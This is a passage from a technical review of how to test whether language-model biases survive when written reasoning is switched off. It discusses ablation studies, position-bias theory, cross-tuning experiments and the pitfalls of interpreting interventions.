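The researchers varied the support for the analyst's figure. Two versions described the same sensible method, but one gave a plausible confidence interval of 72% to 78% and the other gave 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 customer accounts, the interval should be about 3.4 points wide, so a width of 0.06 points is impossible. The method is still a good reason to take the analyst seriously, so impossible statistics should add no influence beyond that of the method alone, but they added about 74% as much as valid ones did.

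Four models each ran with thinking on and off, using the same weights in both conditions. The answer format required them to give the number before explaining it, so with thinking off, any written explanation could not influence the estimate.

According to the paper, scores for valid and impossible statistics differed by no more than 0.03 in any of the four models in either mode. But another of its tables gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 0.72 for valid statistics and 0.64 for impossible ones without any extra prompting, so that model probably did discount the impossible statistics slightly. This 0.08 difference is still small compared with the effect of describing a method and statistics at all, which raised Sonnet's score by 0.53 with thinking and 0.48 without.

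The researchers also checked whether the models could recognise the flaws. When six models reviewed the analyst's claim alone, each identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But in a marketing scenario, where the flaw was a p-value too small for the design of the experiment, no model identified it more than 23% of the time. Because a model can't discount a flaw it doesn't recognise, the retention scenario is better evidence of a failure to use knowledge than the average over all scenarios.

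In the retention scenario, 29% of Sonnet's chains of thought included an objection to the impossible interval, but about half of those still ended by endorsing the analyst, so an objection can appear in the written reasoning without changing the answer much.

The researchers tried to correct the problem with a checklist of statistical errors. The checklist lowered Sonnet's score for impossible statistics by 0.45, but it also lowered the score for valid ones by 0.30. Without the versions with valid statistics, general distrust would have looked like successful detection.

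### Puzzles and games

Removing reasoning can also improve performance. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested models on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people work out the rules of a three-by-three grid and fill in the missing cell. In their text version, each cell contains a string of characters, and a rule might be that the strings get longer across a row, from three characters to five to seven. Models either chose from eight options or wrote the missing string.

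Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning off in the four models that allowed it. Multiple-choice accuracy on the text puzzles rose (p = .021), but accuracy did not change reliably when models wrote the string (p = .83) or chose an option for an image puzzle (p = .173). The researchers suggest that the wrong options confuse models when they reason at length. But they also report that Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast reasoned for so long on this test that they ran out of output space. If those models were among the four, turning reasoning off may have helped because it let them finish. The result is also less certain than p = .021 implies, because the comparison includes only four models and correcting for the three formats raises the p-value to .063.

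In the main condition of the game study by Botos and colleagues, a model reasons before each move and can reread its earlier reasoning. The "action-only" condition turns thinking off and leaves all reasoning out of the game record. If a model wins fewer levels this way, it might be because it can't think before moving or because it can't reread earlier reasoning. A third condition, in which the model reasons before each move but can't see its reasoning from earlier turns, would separate these explanations.

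With both reasoning and notes, the models solved between 11% and 65% of levels, compared with 75% for people. Even with reasoning, models that had won a level once needed more steps than people to win it again, with medians from 45 to 88 compared with 32 for people. Some Qwen models, especially smaller ones, repeated their first winning route exactly, even when they had described a shorter one in their reasoning. To find out whether this inefficiency is a surviving deviation, researchers would need to measure it in the action-only condition as well.

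### What each pattern supports

If a deviation is smaller with reasoning, as Claude's stereotypes were, the model has a tendency that affects its answers less when reasoning is on. This result doesn't show whether the reasoning suppresses a stereotyped answer that arises first, as dual-process theory would predict, or leads to a different answer from the start. It also doesn't show that the association is gone, since it might still influence other tasks.

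If a deviation stays about the same size when written reasoning is removed, the model doesn't need that reasoning to produce it. This conclusion requires a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any change that would matter, so a non-significant difference alone isn't enough. Even if the sizes match very closely, the model may use different processes with and without written reasoning.

When a deviation grows with reasoning, the control and treatment answers need to be examined to see which changed. In the Qwen3 32B case described earlier, the gap between plausible-sounding methods and bare claims grew mainly because the model gave less weight to the bare claims, which is arguably an improvement. If the treatment answers get worse, reasoning has added to the deviation, and only the part that also appears without reasoning has survived the ablation. We can't assume that this part stays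 the same size when the model reasons.

A reversal is a change in the score's sign between the two modes. Comparing only magnitudes would miss it, because +0.15 and −0.15 both have a magnitude of 0.15. The reversals that Kraishan reports are instead relative to people, and they appear both with and without reasoning. His data come closest to a sign change between modes in the availability score, which was +0.03 in the Qwen3 thinking model and negative in its non-reasoning counterpart. That difference is too small to interpret, and the two models have different weights. A large reversal in a single model could mean that reasoning overcorrects a bias, or that the model interprets the question differently once it starts to write. A researcher would have to read the chains of thought to tell which.

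Any of these patterns can also be an artefact of averaging. If reasoning reduces the shift by 0.10 on half the items and increases it by 0.10 on the other half, the deviation will appear unchanged on average, even though it changed on every item. Reporting the change for each item makes this visible.

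## Attributing surviving deviations to architecture, pretraining or later tuning

Suppose the measurements hold up, and the irrelevant stock number still moves the bicycle's price by 70 euros when the model writes no steps. That tendency could come from the design of the network, the training objective (the task that training makes the network better at, usually predicting the next token), the pretraining text, the later tuning, or the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. We can't use an ablation to tell these causes apart. Researchers also use the word "architecture" for several different things, which adds to the confusion.

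### What "architecture" refers to

Strictly, "architecture" means the design of the network, so a claim that transformers as such are prone to anchoring is a claim about architecture. Narrower claims are about one component, such as the causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later tokens. These are easier to test because a researcher can change the component and keep the rest of the design.

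Some papers use "architecture" for differences between whole models. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that DialoGPT-large depends on its chain of thought in early layers and Qwen3-0.6B in late ones, and attributed this to architecture, though the models also differ in training data, age and purpose. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) treats GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini as two architectures because the first follows instructions and the second is optimised for reasoning, but that is a difference in training.

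In the loosest usage, "architectural" means that a behaviour comes from the network rather than the written text. Every deviation that survives a clean ablation is architectural in this sense, so the label adds no information.

### Why switching reasoning off can't settle it

Let $D(r;\,a,o,d,u,s)$ be the size of a deviation, where $r$ is 1 with written reasoning and 0 without it. The other letters stand for architecture, objective, pretraining data, later tuning and seed. An ablation on a hybrid model measures

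$$D(1;\,a,o,d,u,s) - D(0;\,a,o,d,u,s)$$

All five factors are the same on both sides. To find out whether the surviving deviation depends on tuning, a researcher needs a different comparison, in which only the tuning changes:

$$D(0;\,a,o,d,u,s) - D(0;\,a,o,d,u',s)$$

Comparing a reasoning model with a sibling model, as Kraishan had to do for DeepSeek and Qwen, doesn't provide this either, because the two models differ in training as well as in reasoning.

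A chain of thought can also change the size or direction of a deviation while the architecture stays the same. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures position bias, here the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt, in four models with and without a chain of thought. The estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3 8B, reversing the direction of the bias. A scale parameter in the same statistical model also changed, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama, so the sizes may not be directly comparable between conditions, but a change of scale can't explain Qwen's reversal.

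### Changing one factor at a time

The most direct approach is to vary one factor and match the others. For architecture, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV, which pass information along in a running state instead of using standard attention. The study examined over 1,400 checkpoints on more than 110,000 tokens of English. All three architectures went through similar phases in training. Their predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then the statistics of longer and longer sequences. Three simple heuristics (a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding few words, and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level behaviour.

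This is good evidence that the transformer design isn't responsible for those heuristics. It is much weaker evidence about anchoring, which may depend on abilities that word prediction in ordinary English doesn't test. All the models were also trained to predict the next token, so the study can't separate the effect of that objective from the effect of English text.

Researchers can test the effect of pretraining data by adding the same material in different amounts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted one comparison task into training at several frequencies. The models learned it in order of frequency, which difficulty can't explain because the task was always the same. At the same overall frequency, they learned the task less well when the examples came in larger batches with longer gaps between them. The paper's explanation is that updates from common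 tasks undo what a small model has learned about a rare one before it appears again. So a deviation caused by pretraining data may depend on the text's content, order and spacing, and on the model's size.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compares models before and after later tuning. The models had to bet on a key or a hammer after the key had failed. When the rule changed 5% of the time, the base models put 22% on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. The correct probabilities are 21% and 57%. These correct values fit a key that fails one time in five even when the rule hasn't changed. Each failure then multiplies the odds of a change by five, from 1:19 to 5:19 and then 25:19.

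The base models therefore had accurate beliefs but hedged, as their training text did. A player who wants to win should stay with the key when the hammer's probability is 21% and switch completely to the hammer when it is 57%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes moved the models towards this policy. It lowered their bets on the hammer after one failure to 10% and raised their bets on it after two failures to 77%. The architecture and pretraining did not change, so the later training caused the shift.

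*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that randomly initialised transformers have biases specific to their starting weights, and that trained models keep a weak trace of them. A trained model's bias profile correlated more with that of its own starting network than with that of a network from another seed, although the two sets of correlations overlapped. An oddity found in only one model, trained or untrained, could therefore come from its random seed, so the effect of the seed needs a separate check.

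### Swapping the tuning data

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, started with two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model separately on two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used and which consists of conversations, and Flan, which T5's developers had used and which consists of single instructions with answers. With three seeds for each combination, this "cross-tuning" produced 12 models. Biases should be more similar among models tuned on the same dataset if they come from the instruction data, or among models with the same base if they come from the base model.

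The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases in each model, 30 of them from the benchmark that Kraishan later used. They treated a model's scores as a list of 32 numbers and calculated how far apart the lists were. They also used the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance $a$ to the others in its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

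A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups hardly differ.

| Models grouped by | Average silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. When the researchers used thousands of scores for individual scenarios instead, both groupings were significant, but the grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034). They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B tuned by others. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

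The comparison supports the order, but the effect is modest. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with about 4% for models grouped by instruction data. Most of the distance between models remains within a group, and some of it must come from the seeds. Averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the developers' own tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations account for only about a quarter and a third of the variance, respectively, though the researchers call them strong.

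The label "pretraining" is also too broad. OLMo and T5 differ in size and pretraining text, and in architecture, as Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge. OLMo uses a causal mask throughout, while T5 processes the question with an encoder that has none. Their training objectives also differ, because T5 was trained to fill in deleted stretches of text. The experiment shows that the base model matters, but any of these differences could be the reason. Llama2 and Mistral are a closer match because both are causal next-token predictors of similar size, so repeating the experiment with them makes the mask and the objective less likely explanations. But the repeated experiment includes only six models, and Itzhak and colleagues did not control how they were tuned.

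The base models' scores complicate the conclusion further, because neither model had much of this bias before tuning. On "belief valid", a measure of how much believability affects judgments of valid arguments, OLMo went from 0.04 before tuning to −0.32 after it, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their base, so the base seems to determine which way tuning pushes the score. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and tuning brings out. That fits the data, but they assumed a latent bias in their causal model and didn't measure one. This deviation needed both pretraining and tuning, so it may be a mistake to attribute it to only one of them.

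The result covers only supervised instruction tuning. Current reasoning models also go through a lot of reinforcement learning, and the key-and-hammer experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change how a model acts on what it learned in pretraining. To learn where a hybrid model's surviving deviations come from, someone would have to run the cross-tuning design with reinforcement learning as the second factor, and with written reasoning on and off.

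### Position bias, where the architectural claim has a mechanism

Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Researchers call this "lost in the middle", and accuracy plotted against position forms a U. This effect is the best case for an architectural explanation, because one can calculate how the design favours some positions.

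Take three tokens and a causal mask, and suppose that each token divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The first token can only draw on itself, the second draws half from each of the first two, and the third draws a third from each. In the next layer, the third token again averages all three, but the second now contains material from the first. Earlier tokens therefore reach the end by more routes. These are the shares of the third token's content that come from each original token:

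| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this happens in general and not only with equal attention. If $P^{(t)}(j)$ is the share that comes from token $j$ at layer $t$, then for every token after the first,

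$$P^{(t)}(j) \le C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

Here $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token's share approaches 100%. The proof assumes that the weights stay within bounds. It also relies on the fact that softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares, never gives a permitted token a share of exactly zero. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it.

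Position encoding pulls the other way. One kind, the decay mask, subtracts $m$ from an attention score for every token of distance, so that nearby tokens get more attention. For a token at distance $x$, Wu and colleagues show that the share after $t$ layers is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-xm}$$

The first factor is the number of routes through the layers, which grows with distance, and the second is the decay. Their product is greatest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.1$, that is 95 tokens back for 10 layers and 190 for 20. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and strengthening the decay moves it towards the end. Because of the constant factors, the formula predicts these shifts more reliably than the peak's exact location. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, produces a similar but much weaker decay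 in the simplified case that Wu and colleagues analyse.

They then trained small attention-only networks to find the label of a target item among eight labelled items. The position of the right answer was random in training, so the data did not favour any position. At test time, the researchers put identical items in two positions and compared accuracy when the answer was at one or the other. Networks with more layers favoured earlier positions more, whichever encoding they used, and both the decay mask and RoPE reduced the preference. The researchers varied the depth and the encoding while keeping the data neutral, so this comparison can support an architectural claim.

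But these networks didn't show the U-shaped bias towards the first and last positions. It appeared only when Wu and colleagues trained networks with a position encoding on data in which the answer was always first or last. With only a causal mask, the networks learned to prefer the first position but not the last. In their experiments, then, the bias towards the start comes from the architecture, while the U depends on both the architecture and the training data.

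*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports the U in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks, with or without RoPE, and argues that it needs no training. Untrained networks can't answer questions, so this U must be in how strongly each position influences the output, not in accuracy.

Residual connections, which create the residual stream, may explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' theory leaves them out, so each layer replaces a token's content. In the three-token example, suppose each layer instead keeps half of a token's content and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the shares for the first, middle and last tokens are 32%, 24% and 44%, and after three they are 45%, 25% and 30%. The middle token's share is smallest because the last token keeps much of its own content and the first gains from the mask. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*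 (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of mixing in general. It also finds profiles that are often U-shaped, and shows that the collapse onto the first token isn't inevitable once the theory includes residual connections.

Chowdhury reports that the U persists after ordinary pretraining and takes this as confirmation that it is an architectural baseline. The untrained networks show that the architecture produces the U before training. Its persistence is weaker evidence, because training on natural text may also reward attention to beginnings and endings, and Wu and colleagues produced a U with data that does. To separate the effects of architecture and data, someone would have to pretrain a full transformer, including residual connections, on text that doesn't reward attention to those positions.

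An ablation can also change position bias directly. A chain of thought sits between the question and the answer, so removing it shortens the distance between them. If position bias then shrinks or grows, the cause may be the shorter distance and not the loss of the reasoning.

### Deviations traced to the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and his colleagues started from the task that language models learn, predicting the next token, and asked what errors it should lead to. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasoning as a Bayesian analysis. By Bayes' rule,

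$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Only one message fits a given text, so a model should give every other message zero probability, however likely it is as English. But a model may calculate the fit imprecisely. If it treats the correct message as a 20 times better fit than some rival, and the rival is 100 times likelier as English, it will favor the rival by five to one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of such messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

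In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained for long reasoning. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also did better on likely answers in the other three tasks, and tended to use fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was likely.

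The researchers also compared common versions of a task with rare ones, such as sorting words in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. Unlike earlier models, o1 did about equally well on both. Since it was close to 100% on several tasks, they made two of them harder. When all the words to be sorted began with "i", o1 was substantially better at the common order. It scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on acronyms made from second letters, but used far more tokens for the second kind. In an ablation study, equal accuracy with reasoning on can therefore hide a difference in difficulty that may reappear when reasoning is off.

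McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the sensitivity could survive reasoning training. The model may favour likely text as it writes each step, or it may favour lines of reasoning that end in likely answers. They couldn't test either explanation because OpenAI hid the chains of thought.

The main strength of this work is that the researchers made their prediction before they had the results. However, every model they tested was trained to predict text, so they never varied the objective, which weakens the attribution. Likely sentences also resemble the training data, so explanations based on the objective and on the data predict nearly the same results. Researchers could separate the two by training the same network on the same text with a different objective, or by keeping the objective and making the unlikely outputs common in the text.

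No direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist. The closest study is *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses letter-shifting ciphers. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the paper's example correctly, but in its reasoning it often questioned the answer because the output "does not make sense in English", as QwQ-32B had done. The preference for likely text seems to affect the chain of thought here. R1 then failed to encode a text, even though its intermediate steps were correct. These are individual examples, so they don't establish accuracy rates. Newer models may well decode short ciphers almost perfectly, so a replication today would probably need harder items, or token counts as a second measure.

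### Expert routing and reliance on the chain

Many recent models use a mixture of experts. Each layer has several feed-forward parts (the experts) instead of the usual one, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Using their CoT Mediation Index, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that one such model depended on its chain of thought across more layers than other models did. They offer routing as a "plausible explanation", since different experts could take in information from the chain at different depths.

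The evidence comes from one model, Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, on 20 questions. Its average score was above zero in all 32 layers, but this result comes from pooling the questions. On a typical question, about nine layers (27%) were active. The next highest share was 13%, for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. None of the other models had the same data and tuning but no experts, so the difference could come from training. Models without experts also vary a great deal. In the Qwen3 family, 8% of layers were active in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and none in the 4-billion one, a gap that expert routing can't explain.

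The best comparison would be with an otherwise identical dense model. Changing the routing within the same model would take less compute. For example, a researcher could send all tokens of the chain through the same experts and check whether the chain's influence becomes concentrated in fewer layers. Rerouting could damage the model in other ways, so the researcher should also reroute an equal number of tokens outside the chain as a control.

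### "Architecture-dependent" effects in a market game

Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini on Hotelling's model of competition, in which two sellers choose locations and prices, and customers buy wherever the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. Each language model answered eight questions under five conditions. In the "commitment" condition, the prompt told the model to state its analytical framework and commit to it before solving the problem. In the "separation" condition, the model had to state principles, then make predictions, then decide. With three wordings and three repetitions, this gave 720 responses, which GPT-5.2 graded from 0 to 10.

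The commitment instruction raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.21 points and lowered GPT-5-mini's by 0.63. The separation instruction lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.40 and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.31. Singh tested whether each instruction affected the two models differently, correctly using the eight questions as the unit of analysis, and found a significant difference for both (p = .040 for commitment and p = .002 for separation). He compared the models on four instructions, and after a standard correction for four tests, only the separation result would remain significant.

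Singh attributes the pattern to architecture. He argues that a standard model works in a single forward pass without deliberation, so outside structure helps it, while a reasoning model already deliberates, so the extra structure interferes. But GPT-4.1-mini, the standard model, makes a forward pass for every token it writes. The answer format also required both models to write step-by-step derivations, so both reasoned explicitly. The models belong to different generations and may differ in size, data, tuning and network design, and Singh could not match them on any of these. Because he tested only one model of each type, his eight questions can show that these two models respond differently, but not that reasoning models and standard models do in general.

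Singh acknowledges that two models from one company are a narrow basis for his explanation. Varying the effort setting of GPT-5-mini would test it better. If commitment hurts because it duplicates deliberation, it should hurt less at low effort. That result would still be evidence about deliberation rather than architecture.

### Matching the claim to the contrast

The table lists what each kind of attribution requires. Researchers should measure the deviation with written reasoning off, after a manipulation check, and repeat the measurement with written reasoning on if the claim covers both modes. A non-significant difference alone isn't enough to call a deviation "unchanged".

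| Claim about the deviation | Required contrast | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer design causes it | Transformers and other designs with the same data, objective and size | It is equally large in the other designs |
| One component causes it, such as the causal mask or expert routing | Networks that differ only in that component, with several seeds each | It is unchanged when the component changes |
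| It exists before training | Untrained networks with many different seeds | It is absent, or its direction varies with the seed |
| The training objective causes it | The same design and text with a different objective | It is unchanged under the new objective |
| The pretraining data cause it | The same design and objective, with more or less of the relevant text | It is unchanged when the amount of that text changes |
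| Later tuning causes it | One base model before tuning and after tuning on different data | It is already as large in the base model and in every tuned version |
| The base model matters more than the tuning | Several base models crossed with several tuning datasets | Models resemble each other more by tuning data than by base model |
| It is an accident of the seed | The same training repeated with new seeds | It has the same direction and a similar size every time |

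## When comparing behaviour with and without reasoning misleads

Comparing the non-thinking condition with thinking mode can mislead even when every non-thinking answer is a bare price and the manipulation check therefore finds no leakage, because removing the written reasoning may change how the rest of the network behaves.

### Contributions that don't add up

Imagine that researchers could switch written reasoning and one unwritten process on and off separately, and that they measured these accuracies:

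| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Without the unwritten process | 10% | 40% |
| With the unwritten process | 40% | 90% |

Written reasoning is worth 30 points when the unwritten process is off and 50 points when it is on. The difference of 20 points is the interaction:

$$90 - 40 - 40 + 10 = 20$$

An ablation study compares only the two cells in the lower row. Accuracy drops from 90% to 40% without written reasoning, so a researcher might credit written reasoning with 50 points. But switching off the unwritten process would also lower accuracy by 50 points. The two drops sum to 100 points, although the processes together add only 80. Each drop correctly measures the effect of removing one process, but the drops aren't shares of a total.

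Nobody can measure how a real model performs with all of its implicit reasoning removed, because a transformer can't write a chain of thought without computing activations. Comparing thinking and non-thinking modes therefore can't reveal how implicit and explicit reasoning interact. Researchers can partly measure this interaction by suppressing one particular component of the implicit reasoning in both modes.

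The interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. If accuracy with both processes were 80% instead of 90%, the interaction would be 10 percentage points. But either process alone would multiply the odds of a correct answer by six, from 1:9 to 2:3, and both together would multiply them by 36, to 4:1. Since 36 is six times six, there would be no interaction in the odds. An interaction that appears on only one scale is weak evidence that two processes affect each other.

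### Writing can weaken the unwritten process

The comparison also misleads if the unwritten process works differently when the model writes out its reasoning. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found signs of this in 16 models. They used nine sets of problems in which a model sees a few inputs with their outputs and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one problem, the output is whatever follows the first 0 in a list, so [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] becomes [22]. Direct answers beat chain of thought by an average of 5.1 percentage points. On the two sets where they could vary the number of examples, the gap grew as they added more.

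They suspected that the chain of thought lowers accuracy partly by separating the examples from the answer. To test this, they had six models write irrelevant text before answering, either up to eight Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from as high as 400. Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. They also took the models' own reasoning, removed its conclusions, placed it before the examples and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was much higher than with an ordinary chain of thought but still lower than with no reasoning at all. On two sets of problems, the sonnets and countdowns lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

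The models also gave correct answers after writing down wrong rules. Given the list [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], Llama-3.1-405B wrote a program for a mistaken rule about neighbouring numbers. That program returns [89, 21, 53, 40], but the model correctly answered [53, 40, 93]. On MiniSCAN, a task with an invented language, models passed separate tests of both finding and applying the rules on only 5.3% of problems, but they answered 16.7% correctly with chain of thought.

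Zheng and colleagues conclude that unwritten reasoning rescues many answers when the written reasoning fails. Among the correct MiniSCAN answers, they count 3.6 times as many cases where the written rule was wrong and a direct answer was right as cases of the reverse. However, this count uses the direct answer to stand for the unwritten process inside a chain of thought, and their own experiments suggest that writing weakens that process. The Llama example is better evidence because the rule and the answer come from the same response. (All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the accuracy gap may not hold for current ones.)

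The same thing could happen with the bicycle, where the stock number moves the price by 70 euros without reasoning and by 60 with it. A long chain of thought might reduce the number's direct effect to 30 euros and add another 30 by mentioning the number again, so the similar totals don't show that one unwritten process causes most of the shift in both modes. As a partial test, a researcher could have the model recite a sonnet between the description and the price in non-thinking mode. If the shift drops well below 70 euros, the direct effect measured in an immediate answer is a poor guide to the direct effect after a chain of thought.

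### Conditions that were rare in training

A model may fail under a condition that was rare or absent in training because the condition is unfamiliar, even if it has the ability the researcher wants to measure. For example, a model that nearly always reasoned before answering in its later training might estimate the price of a bicycle poorly when it has to answer immediately. If a few examples of direct answers to unrelated questions fix the problem, the model could already value a bicycle but lacked practice with the format.

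An unfamiliar condition can also create a bias. A disrupted model may copy a number from the prompt, and if that number is the stock number, the result will look like unusually strong anchoring.

Altering activations raises the same concern, and how serious it is depends on the replacement value. Suppose a component outputs a value between 9 and 11, depending on the question, and a later layer subtracts 10 and uses the result, which is normally between −1 and 1. If the researcher replaces the component's output with zero, the result is −10, far outside the usual range. Replacing the output with its average, 10, gives a result of 0, which removes the information about the question but keeps the constant part of the output. Copying the output from another question might give −1, which is a normal value but carries the wrong information.

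| Method | Replacement for the component's output | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Later layers treat zero as missing information |
| Mean ablation | The average over many questions | The average is neutral and resembles outputs that really occur |
| Resample ablation | The output from another question | The other question brings in no information that affects the result in its own way |

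Mean ablation can go wrong because a component's average output may be a value it never produces. For example, a component that only ever outputs 9 or 11 could have an average of 10. Resample ablation instead uses the component's output on another question. This keeps each component's output realistic, but the combination of activations may still be one that no real question would produce. The results also vary with the question chosen, so researchers need to average over several.

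### Wrong answers that aren't failures of reasoning

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the attention heads that support step-by-step reasoning in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They copied head activations from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one and selected the heads that brought the model's output closest to its output with a chain of thought. Then they zero-ablated the selected heads, about 12 per problem out of 336, on 32 short maths problems. As controls, they ablated heads that they had selected with random activations in place of real ones, and heads chosen purely at random. These are the accuracies:

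| Ablated heads | Step-by-step prompt | Direct-answer prompt | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected with chain-of-thought activations | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected with random activations | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Chosen purely at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

In the first column, removing the selected heads eliminated every correct answer. Removing random heads also lowered the score by 28 points, so a good part of the drop may be general damage. Removing the heads selected with random activations left only four correct answers. Dura and colleagues point out that this selection method tends to pick heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. With only 32 problems, a difference of four could easily be chance.

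The examples of wrong answers are even more informative. One problem asks how many tiles of four square feet will cover a floor measuring 2 by 12 feet. The ablated model calculated that 2 times 12 is 24, then kept repeating this line and never reached "The answer is". On a problem about nails and planks, it wrote that John wanted to divide 24 planks equally among 6 friends. In the prompt's worked example, John divides 24 cookies among 6 friends. With the direct-answer prompt, the model answered one problem with 7.0, which was the answer to the example. It also completed "28.0 − 15.0 =" with 28.0.

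The ablation therefore disrupted several abilities, including stopping, keeping the example apart from the question, and basic arithmetic. Dura and colleagues accept this and describe the heads as supporting other functions as well as reasoning. They don't report how often each kind of error occurred, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 0% was a loss of reasoning. A researcher could measure part of this by adding "The answer is" after the ablated model's text and scoring what comes next. Any correct answers would be ones the model had worked out but failed to state.

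### Compensation by later layers

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how a seven-billion-parameter language model recalls facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. It measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

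For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they might use. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, if a layer adds 2.0 to the answer's score, later layers might make up 1.4 after its removal. The score would fall by only 0.6, and a researcher might conclude that the layer hardly matters.

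Some developers train networks with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and could teach it to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause, but they don't know what else causes it. They tested one older model on one kind of task, so the 70% figure may not hold for other models or tasks.

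Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles and −1 means opposite directions. If both contributions have the same length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

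Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a layer therefore leaves the next layer with less to correct, which changes its output too. Part of what looks like a repair may be the next layer making less of its routine correction.

Because a model can compensate for an ablation, a bias that survives could come from a backup process that does little in the intact model. A bias that hardly changes when a researcher suppresses a component may also still depend on that component in normal use. Measuring the direct effects of later components before and after the ablation can reveal either case. Models can also compensate in text, as when Gemma wrote longer notes after researchers disabled its reasoning.

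### Why a double dissociation doesn't prove two systems

Researchers often use dissociations to argue that tasks rely on separate processes. In a single dissociation, an intervention affects one task but not another. For example, turning reasoning off might lower a model's maths score from 90% to 60% but leave its vocabulary score at 95%. The vocabulary questions could use a different process, or they could just be easy enough for a weakened version of the same process to answer.

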